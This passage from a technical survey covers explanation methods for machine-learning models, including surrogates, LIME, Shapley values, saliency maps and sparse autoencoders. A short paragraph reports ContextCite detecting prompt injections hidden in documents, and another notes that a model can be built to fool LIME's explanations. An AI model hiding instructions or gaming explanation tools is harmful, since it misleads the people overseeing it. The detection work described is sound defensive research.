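LIME's formula applies only near one input, whereas a global surrogate imitates the model on all inputs, so people can read it once and use it for every prediction. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, built one for DR-CAML, a neural network with more than six million parameters that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. For each of the 8,922 codes, they trained a linear model to predict the network's log-probability from the words in a summary, without using the true codes.

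On new summaries, the surrogate predicted which codes DR-CAML would assign with an average AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.734 for linear models trained on the true codes. AUC measures only how well the surrogate ranks the summaries for each code. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as an assigned code, the F1 score was 0.416 over all decisions together and 0.052 averaged over codes. They think the F1 scores are low largely because the surrogate's scores aren't proper probabilities. The surrogate was also a poor replacement for DR-CAML, since 48.3% of its eight top-ranked codes were correct, compared with 70.1% for DR-CAML.

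A global surrogate has two advantages over LIME. It learns from real documents instead of altered ones, and a user can check whether it agrees with the network on a particular patient before relying on its explanation. But the two models can produce the same output for different reasons, as Rudin argued about ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS. LIME's dependence on altered inputs is also a security weakness, because someone can build a model that behaves differently on those inputs, which makes LIME's explanation misleading.

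### Which passages led to an answer

Language model assistants often answer questions from documents in their context, such as search results. Context attribution is the task of identifying which parts of those documents led to a given answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to this problem. It deletes random sets of sentences from the context and measures how likely the model still is to produce the same answer, which doesn't require generating a new one. It then fits a linear formula to the log-odds of that probability, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

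The penalty lets ContextCite work with few queries because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98. On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 queries generally matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. Leave-one-out by definition finds the single sentence whose removal matters most, so ContextCite's advantage over it must come from tests that remove several sentences at once. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini.

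ContextCite finds the sentences that caused a model's answer, which may not be sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, that sentence should get a high score. This helps identify prompt injections, where an attacker hides instructions in a document. When an injected instruction had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

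Several later methods use similar deletions. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, TracLLM searches long contexts for the passages that influence the output, and TokenShapley estimates Shapley-style values for single tokens. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested these three and ContextCite on facts that a model had also learned in training. In their example, a passage correctly states that a function exists in an older version of a programming library. If the model already learned this in training, deleting the passage changes the output little, so the passage's score may be close to zero.

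Trinh and colleagues compared a model's ranking of passages before and after fine-tuning that put some of the same knowledge into its weights. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They also tried to use the scores to tell whether the model had learned a passage's content in training, and concluded that this didn't work.

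Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful because they think a passage with relevant knowledge contributes whether or not the model needs it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead want the method to attribute an answer to no part of the context if the answer comes from training. A score that measures the effect of the text ought to fall when the text stops having an effect. But a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content in training, so someone who deletes low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence needed to check the answer.

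The amount of computation remains a problem for long prompts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to estimate every leave-one-out score doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, their algorithm needs on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε evaluations, or roughly 200 times an unspecified constant when ε = 0.01. It computes the direct effect of each token from the gradient, estimates the remaining effects from random changes to all the tokens at once, and individually tests the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

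The guarantee assumes that the model is stable, which roughly means that the effects of interactions between tokens shrink rapidly as the interactions become more complicated. Liaw and colleagues found evidence for this in a model with about a billion parameters. The algorithm also needs gradients and a way to suppress tokens partially, so it doesn't work through an ordinary interface. Reducing the computation doesn't fix leave-one-out's usual weakness with repeated facts. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to decide which passages to discard, found leave-one-out reasonable on a small budget but Shapley values better for accuracy and robustness.

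### A comparison on small decision models

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) compared leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP on a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing text. Such models suit these methods because queries are fast and the output is already numeric. An explanation based on 512 queries took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models. Delaunay estimates that the same explanation would take about 15 seconds for an ordinary language model that outputs a single token, and between 4 and 41 minutes for one that writes out its answer.

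The first test used 100 texts and a model with 800 million parameters. Some were sentence pairs from e-SNLI, and others were artificial notes about emergency patients whose urgency the model had to judge.

| Measure | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, sentence pairs (higher is better) | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| Sufficiency, sentence pairs (lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 0.528 |
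| Comprehensiveness, patient notes | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
| Sufficiency, patient notes | 0.059 | −0.022 | −0.065 | 0.393 |

All three methods did far better than random, and LIME and KernelSHAP scored similarly. The negative values mean that the model was more confident with only the top words than with the whole note. These results came from deleting words. When Delaunay replaced the words with a mask placeholder instead, LIME's comprehensiveness on the sentence pairs fell from 0.663 to 0.577, while the score for random words rose from 0.195 to 0.297. The placeholder itself apparently disturbs the model.

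The second test planted a reason in the instructions, which were to classify a routine note as urgent if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet". Delaunay kept only the cases in which one of four models followed the rule, which left 22 to 28 cases for each rule in the table. The figures are the share of the code words that each method ranked at the top.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
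|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two code words, either is enough | 71.4% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Three code words, any is enough | 64.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Two code words, both needed | 100% | 98.1% | 100% |

Leave-one-out failed on redundant words, as expected. LIME probably failed because of how it weights the perturbed copies. The effect of a redundant code word appears only when the others are missing, and LIME gives little weight to copies with that much deleted. KernelSHAP, by contrast, gives nearly empty texts as much weight as nearly complete ones.

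Despite its perfect scores, KernelSHAP can't distinguish cases where either of two words is enough from cases where both are needed. If the two words together raise a score from 0 to 1, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases. Measuring the interaction separates them. The interaction is the score with both words, minus the scores with each word alone, plus the score with neither. It is −1 if either word is enough and +1 if both are needed. A negative value doesn't always mean the words are redundant, since the interaction is also −0.7 for "not good", where "not" reverses "good".

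Interactions were easier to detect from log-odds than from probabilities. If a patient note contains two alarming signs, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. With three redundant code words, Delaunay's method identified the rule in 57.1% of cases from probabilities and 89.3% from log-odds. When two words were both needed, however, it did slightly worse from log-odds (92%) than from probabilities (100%).

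The methods ranked differently on plausibility. For the patient notes, 55.1% of leave-one-out's top words came from the sentences with the real clinical signs, compared with 50.0% for LIME and 48.3% for KernelSHAP. All of these results come from a single author, who was also promoting the log-odds version of KernelSHAP. The planted rules are much simpler than the reasons behind most predictions.

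### Unstable and conflicting explanations

Delaunay also measured how much the rankings depend on the number of queries by comparing rankings from smaller samples with one based on 1,024 queries, for ten texts. On the multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation (where 1 means the same order) was 0.62 with 128 queries and 0.79 with 512 for LIME, and 0.67 and 0.84 for KernelSHAP. Even with 512 queries, rerunning the method with a larger sample would change the order of some words. More queries reduce this noise, and a user can estimate how much remains by repeating the explanation with different random samples.

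Running a method for longer won't resolve its disagreements with other methods. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported that popular methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that practitioners tend to choose between them by ad hoc rules. A practitioner with no better rule may keep the explanation that looks most sensible, which favours plausibility over faithfulness.

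*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) helps explain such conflicts. It treats KernelSHAP and other methods as cases of one procedure, which approximates a model near an input. Each method is defined by the kind of simple model it fits, how it changes the input and how it measures error. Two methods that change the input differently approximate the model in different places, so both can be right. In the "not good" example, the scores of −0.3 and +0.05 for "good" would still differ even with unlimited computing power.

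Faithfulness measures don't settle which method to use either, because they involve the same kinds of choices, as Shanklin and colleagues showed. A user first has to decide what the attribution scores should mean. Leave-one-out suits someone considering a single change to the input, and Shapley values suit someone dividing a total among several causes.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

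This can happen with a hypothetical lender that gives every applicant with a co-signer a score of 1. Applicants without a co-signer get 2 if they have a job and −2 if they don't. All four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 0.5. For an applicant with both a co-signer and a job, the co-signer alone guarantees the score of 1, so the job is irrelevant by this definition.

| Order | Effect of co-signer | Effect of job |
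|---|---|---|
| Co-signer first | +0.5 | 0 |
| Job first | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| **Shapley value** | **0** | **+0.5** |

The method gives all the credit to the feature that makes no difference to the score and none to the feature that guarantees it. The calculation is exact, so sampling error can't explain this result. The features are also independent, so marginal and conditional absence give the same result.

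Shapley values divide the gap between this applicant's score and an average that includes people without co-signers, for whom a job matters a great deal. A defender can therefore say they were never meant to identify guarantees, but few people who read "co-signer: 0" would understand it that way. Someone who used the explanation to decide which facts to verify would check the applicant's job and ignore the co-signer.

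The formula can also give the other answer if it divides a different quantity. If the payoff is 1 when the known facts guarantee the applicant's score and 0 otherwise, the co-signer gets 1 and the job gets 0. The guarantee is easy to check for this lender because there are only four kinds of applicant. For a neural network that takes whole documents as input, checking every possible input is usually infeasible, so in practice users get the version based on averages.

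## Explanations from gradients inside the model

Gradient methods need no annotated explanations, but they need access to the model's internals. LIME and KernelSHAP may have to run a model thousands of times to explain one prediction. A developer who has the weights can instead run the network once forwards and once backwards. The backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to every input value. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so measuring each slope with a separate query would take far longer.

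### When a score has levelled off

The plain gradient treats a feature as important if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. For a score of 3a + 2b, the gradients are 3 for a and 2 for b, which describes the model completely. The method fails when a score has levelled off, as in this function of one feature:

- f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises from 0 to 1 as the feature x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature raised the score by 1.

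Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x:

- attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope for feature i between b and x

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Other baselines give other answers for the same model and the same input:

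| Baseline | Distance to x = 2 | Average slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each attribution equals the model's output at x = 2 minus its output at the baseline. With several features, the attributions sum to this difference. The choice of baseline can also hide features the model uses. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets zero attribution because it doesn't differ from the baseline, however much the network relies on it. B-cos networks needed inverted colours as extra inputs to avoid the same problem.

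Software estimates the average slope from a sample of points along the line, often between 20 and 100. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in output, the estimate needs more points. The inputs along the line, such as half-darkened photographs or blends of a word and a padding token, may also be unlike anything in the training data, and using more points doesn't fix that.

*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes the requirements that led Sundararajan and colleagues to integrated gradients. If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the example above. Two networks that give the same output for every input must also get the same attributions, even if they compute the output differently. Integrated gradients meets this requirement,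 so it can't distinguish between two internal calculations that always give the same output, even though it needs access to the network's internals.

Networks that perform equally well can still get different attribution maps. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained on the same heart traces from different random seeds. All performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. This doesn't break the requirement, because networks with similar accuracy can give different outputs for many inputs, and these networks may have learned to use different parts of the trace. But it is a problem for a cardiologist who hopes to learn from the map which part of a heartbeat indicates disease.

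### What other methods pass back

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer produces a set of small grids, called feature maps, each of which shows where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per pattern, then computes a heatmap:

- heat at a position = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

A₁ is the value of the first feature map at that position and α₁ is its weight. For example, if the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, a position with values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position with values of 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which the method replaces with 0. The method then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, so it shares ProtoPNet's problem that a cell may depend on pixels far outside the area it covers.

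Guided backpropagation carries gradients back to the pixels but discards the negative ones at each ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, input). This gives much sharper pictures than the plain gradient. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these pictures by Grad-CAM's heatmap.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes shares of the score backward through the network instead of slopes. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the shares in every layer add up to the original score. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. The rule for dividing the shares is a convention, and its variants treat negative contributions differently. For networks built from ReLUs without added constants, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient.

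Transformers need different methods because attention mixes information between positions at every layer. One early method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace information from input to output. But a high attention weight may have little effect on the prediction. In 2021, Hila Chefer and colleagues therefore combined attention with relevance scores passed back from the output, so that attention counts for more where it influenced the prediction.

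### Masks found by optimisation

Gradients can also guide a search for the part of the input that matters. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use the same kind of mask as in their model for rationales, but search for it separately for each text or photograph given to a finished classifier. A word with a mask value of 0.7 becomes a blend of 70% word and 30% padding. The search adjusts the values to minimise:

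- cost = −log P(class | kept part) + log P(class | removed part) + size penalty + roughness penalty

The kept part should produce the class on its own, and the removed part should not. The roughness penalty favours connected phrases and regions over scattered words and pixels. Brinner and Zarrieß call the method model-agnostic because it works with many kinds of network, but it needs gradients. It takes hundreds of passes through the network, or two to three minutes for a film review and about one minute for a photograph.

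The comparison between the masks and other methods used 500 ImageNet photographs, a convolutional network (ResNet-101) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Method | ResNet: sufficiency | ResNet: comprehensiveness | ViT: sufficiency | ViT: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask | 0.196 | 0.612 | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.600 | 0.161 | 0.640 |
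| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.641 | 0.261 | 0.641 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.343 | 0.630 | not tested | not tested |
| Plain gradient | 0.442 | 0.599 | 0.355 | 0.528 |
| Attention rollout | not tested | not tested | 0.205 | 0.580 |
| Chefer's relevance method | not tested | not tested | 0.176 | 0.608 |

The optimised masks have the best sufficiency, but on the ResNet their lead over Grad-CAM is negligible, and Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass. Integrated gradients has the best comprehensiveness in the table, perhaps because removing key pixels all over a photograph is an effective way to disrupt a network's predictions. Brinner and Zarrieß designed their method to avoid removing scattered pixels in this way.

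On film reviews, Shapley values scored better than the masks on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.728 against 0.518. Brinner and Zarrieß find this unsurprising because their method of estimating Shapley values is close to how the measures are calculated. The same objection applies to their own masks, because the search for a mask optimises almost exactly the quantities used in the two measures.

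A small setting also made a large difference on the film reviews. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so integrated gradients gives each word a list of scores, which the user has to combine into one. Comprehensiveness was 0.528 when Brinner and Zarrieß added the scores up, but only 0.274 when they ignored the signs and used the scores' overall magnitude.

### Replacing the learned weights

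A saliency map for a trained network should change if someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on several image networks. In Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, they replaced the weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and ending with a completely random network.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly did, even when nothing the network had learned was left. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using any model. A person could easily mistake a neat outline of a bird for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

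For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure used. The bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, so pixels that had counted for the prediction now often counted against it. The outline survives because the method multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, that distance is the photograph, so even random slopes produce a noisy picture of the bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation. Without the multiplication, the maps did change when the weights were randomised.

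Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images and did no better than guessing on new ones, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can produce such results. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map for a random network might reasonably highlight it too. They built tasks in which the right map was known and should differ from a random network's. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so its maps can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence consists mainly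 of example maps, and it doesn't show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the use of the test to rank methods. A method that produces pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Replacing some of the weights may also leave much of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet, connections that skip a layer carry information past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too. When they blurred the regions each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat plain and integrated gradients.

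Binder and several of his colleagues helped invent relevance propagation, which does badly on the randomisation test, so they have a stake in the argument. Their point about noise is still right. Their point about preserved behaviour is convincing for partly randomised networks, but it doesn't justify a map that stays the same when every layer is random. They accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation at all, which seems to be the most it can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still treats the change in its maps under randomisation as a sign that they show what the model detects, but random noise would also have changed.

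### One attribution, several behaviours

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a more general limit on attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

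The intuition needs only one feature. These four invented models include the levelled-off function from earlier, and the input is again x = 2 with a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
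| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knows only that the attribution is 1 can't tell whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The first and last models behave identically around x = 2, but their attributions are 1 and 0. With a single feature, completeness alone determines these values, so integrated gradients and Shapley values must agree on them. For inputs with many features, the proof uses models that depend on only one feature, and linearity reduces that feature's score to the one-feature case.

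The theorem has two further conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bends elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do. Under these conditions, no rule for deciding from the attribution whether, say, the output rises or falls near the input can guarantee better results than a coin toss. Any such rule's guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms.

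People do use attributions in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, although those values alone don't justify that conclusion.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. In the table, the gradient distinguishes the rising, falling and level models. It is always reliable for small enough changes, but it wouldn't show that lowering x from 2 to 0.5 halves the first model's output.

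A guarantee that fails in the worst case might still hold for most trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well explanation methods could answer two questions about changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. The first was whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the second was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data. Every method was close to guessing on images, but those questions were about single pixels, which few people would want to ask about.

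### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. If a rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision, the lender can enter a higher income and look at the result.

They also calculate how many queries are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, assuming the output can't change faster than the feature does. By their formula, five randomly chosen values are enough to find out with over 90% reliability whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an x-ray, take about 20,000. Their method never gives false positives.

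Direct queries can still produce out-of-distribution inputs, and they require someone to think of the question. A heatmap may highlight a watermark that nobody had thought to ask about, and the developer can then change the watermark and run the model again to test whether it affects the output.

### What the model uses and what predicts the outcome

Another dispute concerns features that are unrelated to the outcome on their own. Suppose a thermometer reading is the patient's temperature plus an error caused by the heat of the room, and a second sensor measures only that error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The gradient of its output with respect to the second reading is therefore −1, even though that reading alone gives no information about whether the patient is ill.

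*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values for assigning importance to such features, known as suppressors. The criticism is fair if the goal is to find signs of illness. But the model uses the second sensor, so a faithful explanation has to include it.

The same distinction affects *GECOBench*, a benchmark of texts in which the researchers control the words that indicate gender. Integrated gradients did better than random scores but worse than Pattern Variant, a method designed to find features statistically associated with the answer. Since the benchmark defines correctness by that association, the gap doesn't show that integrated gradients was less faithful to the model.

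Like ProtoPNet's boxes, even an accurate heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) try to show both by combining relevance propagation with named concepts such as "yellow beak". Other models supply the names and find the matching image regions, so nobody has to label them. ConEx multiplies a map of where each concept appears by a map of relevance, so a region counts only if it is high on both.

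Elisha and colleagues report that ConEx beats existing methods in their own tests of faithfulness, though its maps for single images work only for convolutional networks. The multiplication could also hide a network's reliance on features outside the object. BagNet, for example, recognised a tench partly by the fingers of the person holding it. ConEx keeps only concepts that describe the class and cover the object, so it would probably discard "fingers", and the final map could show little sign that the network had used them.

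## Finding concepts inside a model that is already trained

ConEx can only find concepts that another model has already named. Other methods look for recurring patterns in a trained network's activations, the numbers its units output, and name those patterns afterwards. Since no person labels anything, researchers need to test whether the network uses each concept and whether the name fits it.

### Concepts from pieces of photographs

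Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published ACE, short for "automatic concept-based explanations", in 2019. It finds concepts for one class of image at a time, for example "zebra":

1. ACE cuts photographs of zebras into segments, which are patches of similar colour and texture.
2. It enlarges each segment, runs it through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. It groups segments with similar activations. One group might contain stripes and another grass.
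4. For each group, it finds the direction in activation space that best separates its segments from random images. The group's score is the share of zebra photographs in which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

If the step raises the score in 45 of 50 photographs, the concept gets 0.9. This measure ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the score by a trivial amount in every photograph gets a perfect 1.0. ACE can still find concepts nobody thought to look for. In one ImageNet network, it found that the players' jerseys mattered more for "basketball" than the ball did. But ACE gives the network enlarged segments on a plain background, which are another example of damaged inputs.

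CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, uses crops of the photographs and lets each crop contain several concepts. It approximates the activations as a sum:

- activations ≈ amount₁ × direction₁ + amount₂ × direction₂ + …

None of the numbers can be negative, so concepts can add to each other but never cancel out. Suppose "stripes" has the direction (1, 2, 0) and "grass" has (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations of (2, 5, 1) is then two parts stripes and one part grass. To measure each concept's importance, CRAFT varies the amounts of the concepts at random and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the class score comes from each one. Unlike ACE's score, this measure reflects the size of the effect. In tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's answers, CRAFT helped significantly in two of three scenarios.

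### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT describes one class with a handful of concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies a similar idea to everything a language model processes, using tens of thousands of concepts or more, called features. Researchers turned to SAEs because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, features rarely interfere because only a few are active at a time.

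An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list z of feature values, most of them 0. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises:

- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature values)

The first term makes the features preserve the information in the activations. The second makes the SAE use only a few features for each activation. Without the second term, the SAE could reproduce the activations using features that people can't interpret.

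In an invented example, a network has two units and its SAE has three features: "striped" with direction (1, 0), "horse-like" with (0, 1) and "zebra" with (0.6, 0.8). A text about zebras produces the activations (3, 4), and λ is 0.1.

| Active features | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| "Striped" at 3, "horse-like" at 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "Zebra" at 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
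| "Zebra" at 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The last row has the lowest loss, so the penalty makes the feature slightly too weak. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

The table also shows a more basic problem. Two of the explanations reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the loss is lower for "zebra" because it is shorter. But the network might compute "striped" and "horse-like" separately and use them separately in later layers. The SAE would not show this, and its "striped" feature would be inactive for zebras. Researchers call such failures absorption.

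### Naming a feature and testing the name

A trained SAE is a list of unnamed directions, and there can be tens of thousands of them, too many to name by hand. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a standard procedure to name each direction, or feature, automatically. They collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly and ask GPT-4o-mini what the passages have in common. A typical answer is "sentiment terms". To test the name, they give it to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini with 100 new passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and ask it to predict which ones activate the feature. The score is the fraction of passages the copy classifies correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

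This test can give high scores to names that are too broad. If a feature responds only to the word "goalkeeper" but is named "football", the predictions will be nearly perfect, because few of the 50 random passages mention football. The test also covers only what activates a feature, not its effect on the model's output.

SAE features can get high interpretability scores even when the model has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. The later version of the study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". A likely reason for the similarity is that even a random network gives each word its own pattern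 of activations, so an SAE can find a feature for, say, the word "average". Naming the feature after that word would describe the text correctly but reveal nothing about what the model had learned.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right number of features and level of sparsity. A known feature counted as found if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction.

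When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, but the other three each found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

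An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong features. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often this happens in language models, where nobody knows the true features or whether they resemble random directions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that features should be harder to recover from real activations, because the artificial features in their experiment were independent of one another. TopK again did best when they tested the designs on a more structured artificial benchmark. But on a real language model, its advantage over partly random versions of itself was no clearer than the other designs' advantage over theirs.

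### Partly random autoencoders

For the tests on real models, they made three handicapped versions of each SAE:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

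If the usual measures detect real features, the fully trained SAE should easily score highest. Besides interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues used two such measures. Sparse probing checks whether a single feature is enough to classify texts by a property such as sentiment. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". The edit should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

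The headline results compare the trained SAE with the best handicapped version on each measure. The trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, and the best handicapped version scored 0.87. Their scores were 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on causal editing. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs had 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time.

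| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the evaluation, not a judgment of SAEs. The table supports their narrower conclusion better than the claim, common in summaries of the paper, that trained SAEs are no better than random.

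No single handicapped version matches the trained SAE on everything. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail completely at one half of the task and succeed at the other. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to the score for having no effect. On the other two layers, even the trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so the close results there mean little. Across all layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

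The interpretability result is also less surprising than it seems, because a feature's name depends on which passages activate it, and the encoder determines that. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder was still trained freely. When the encoder itself was frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

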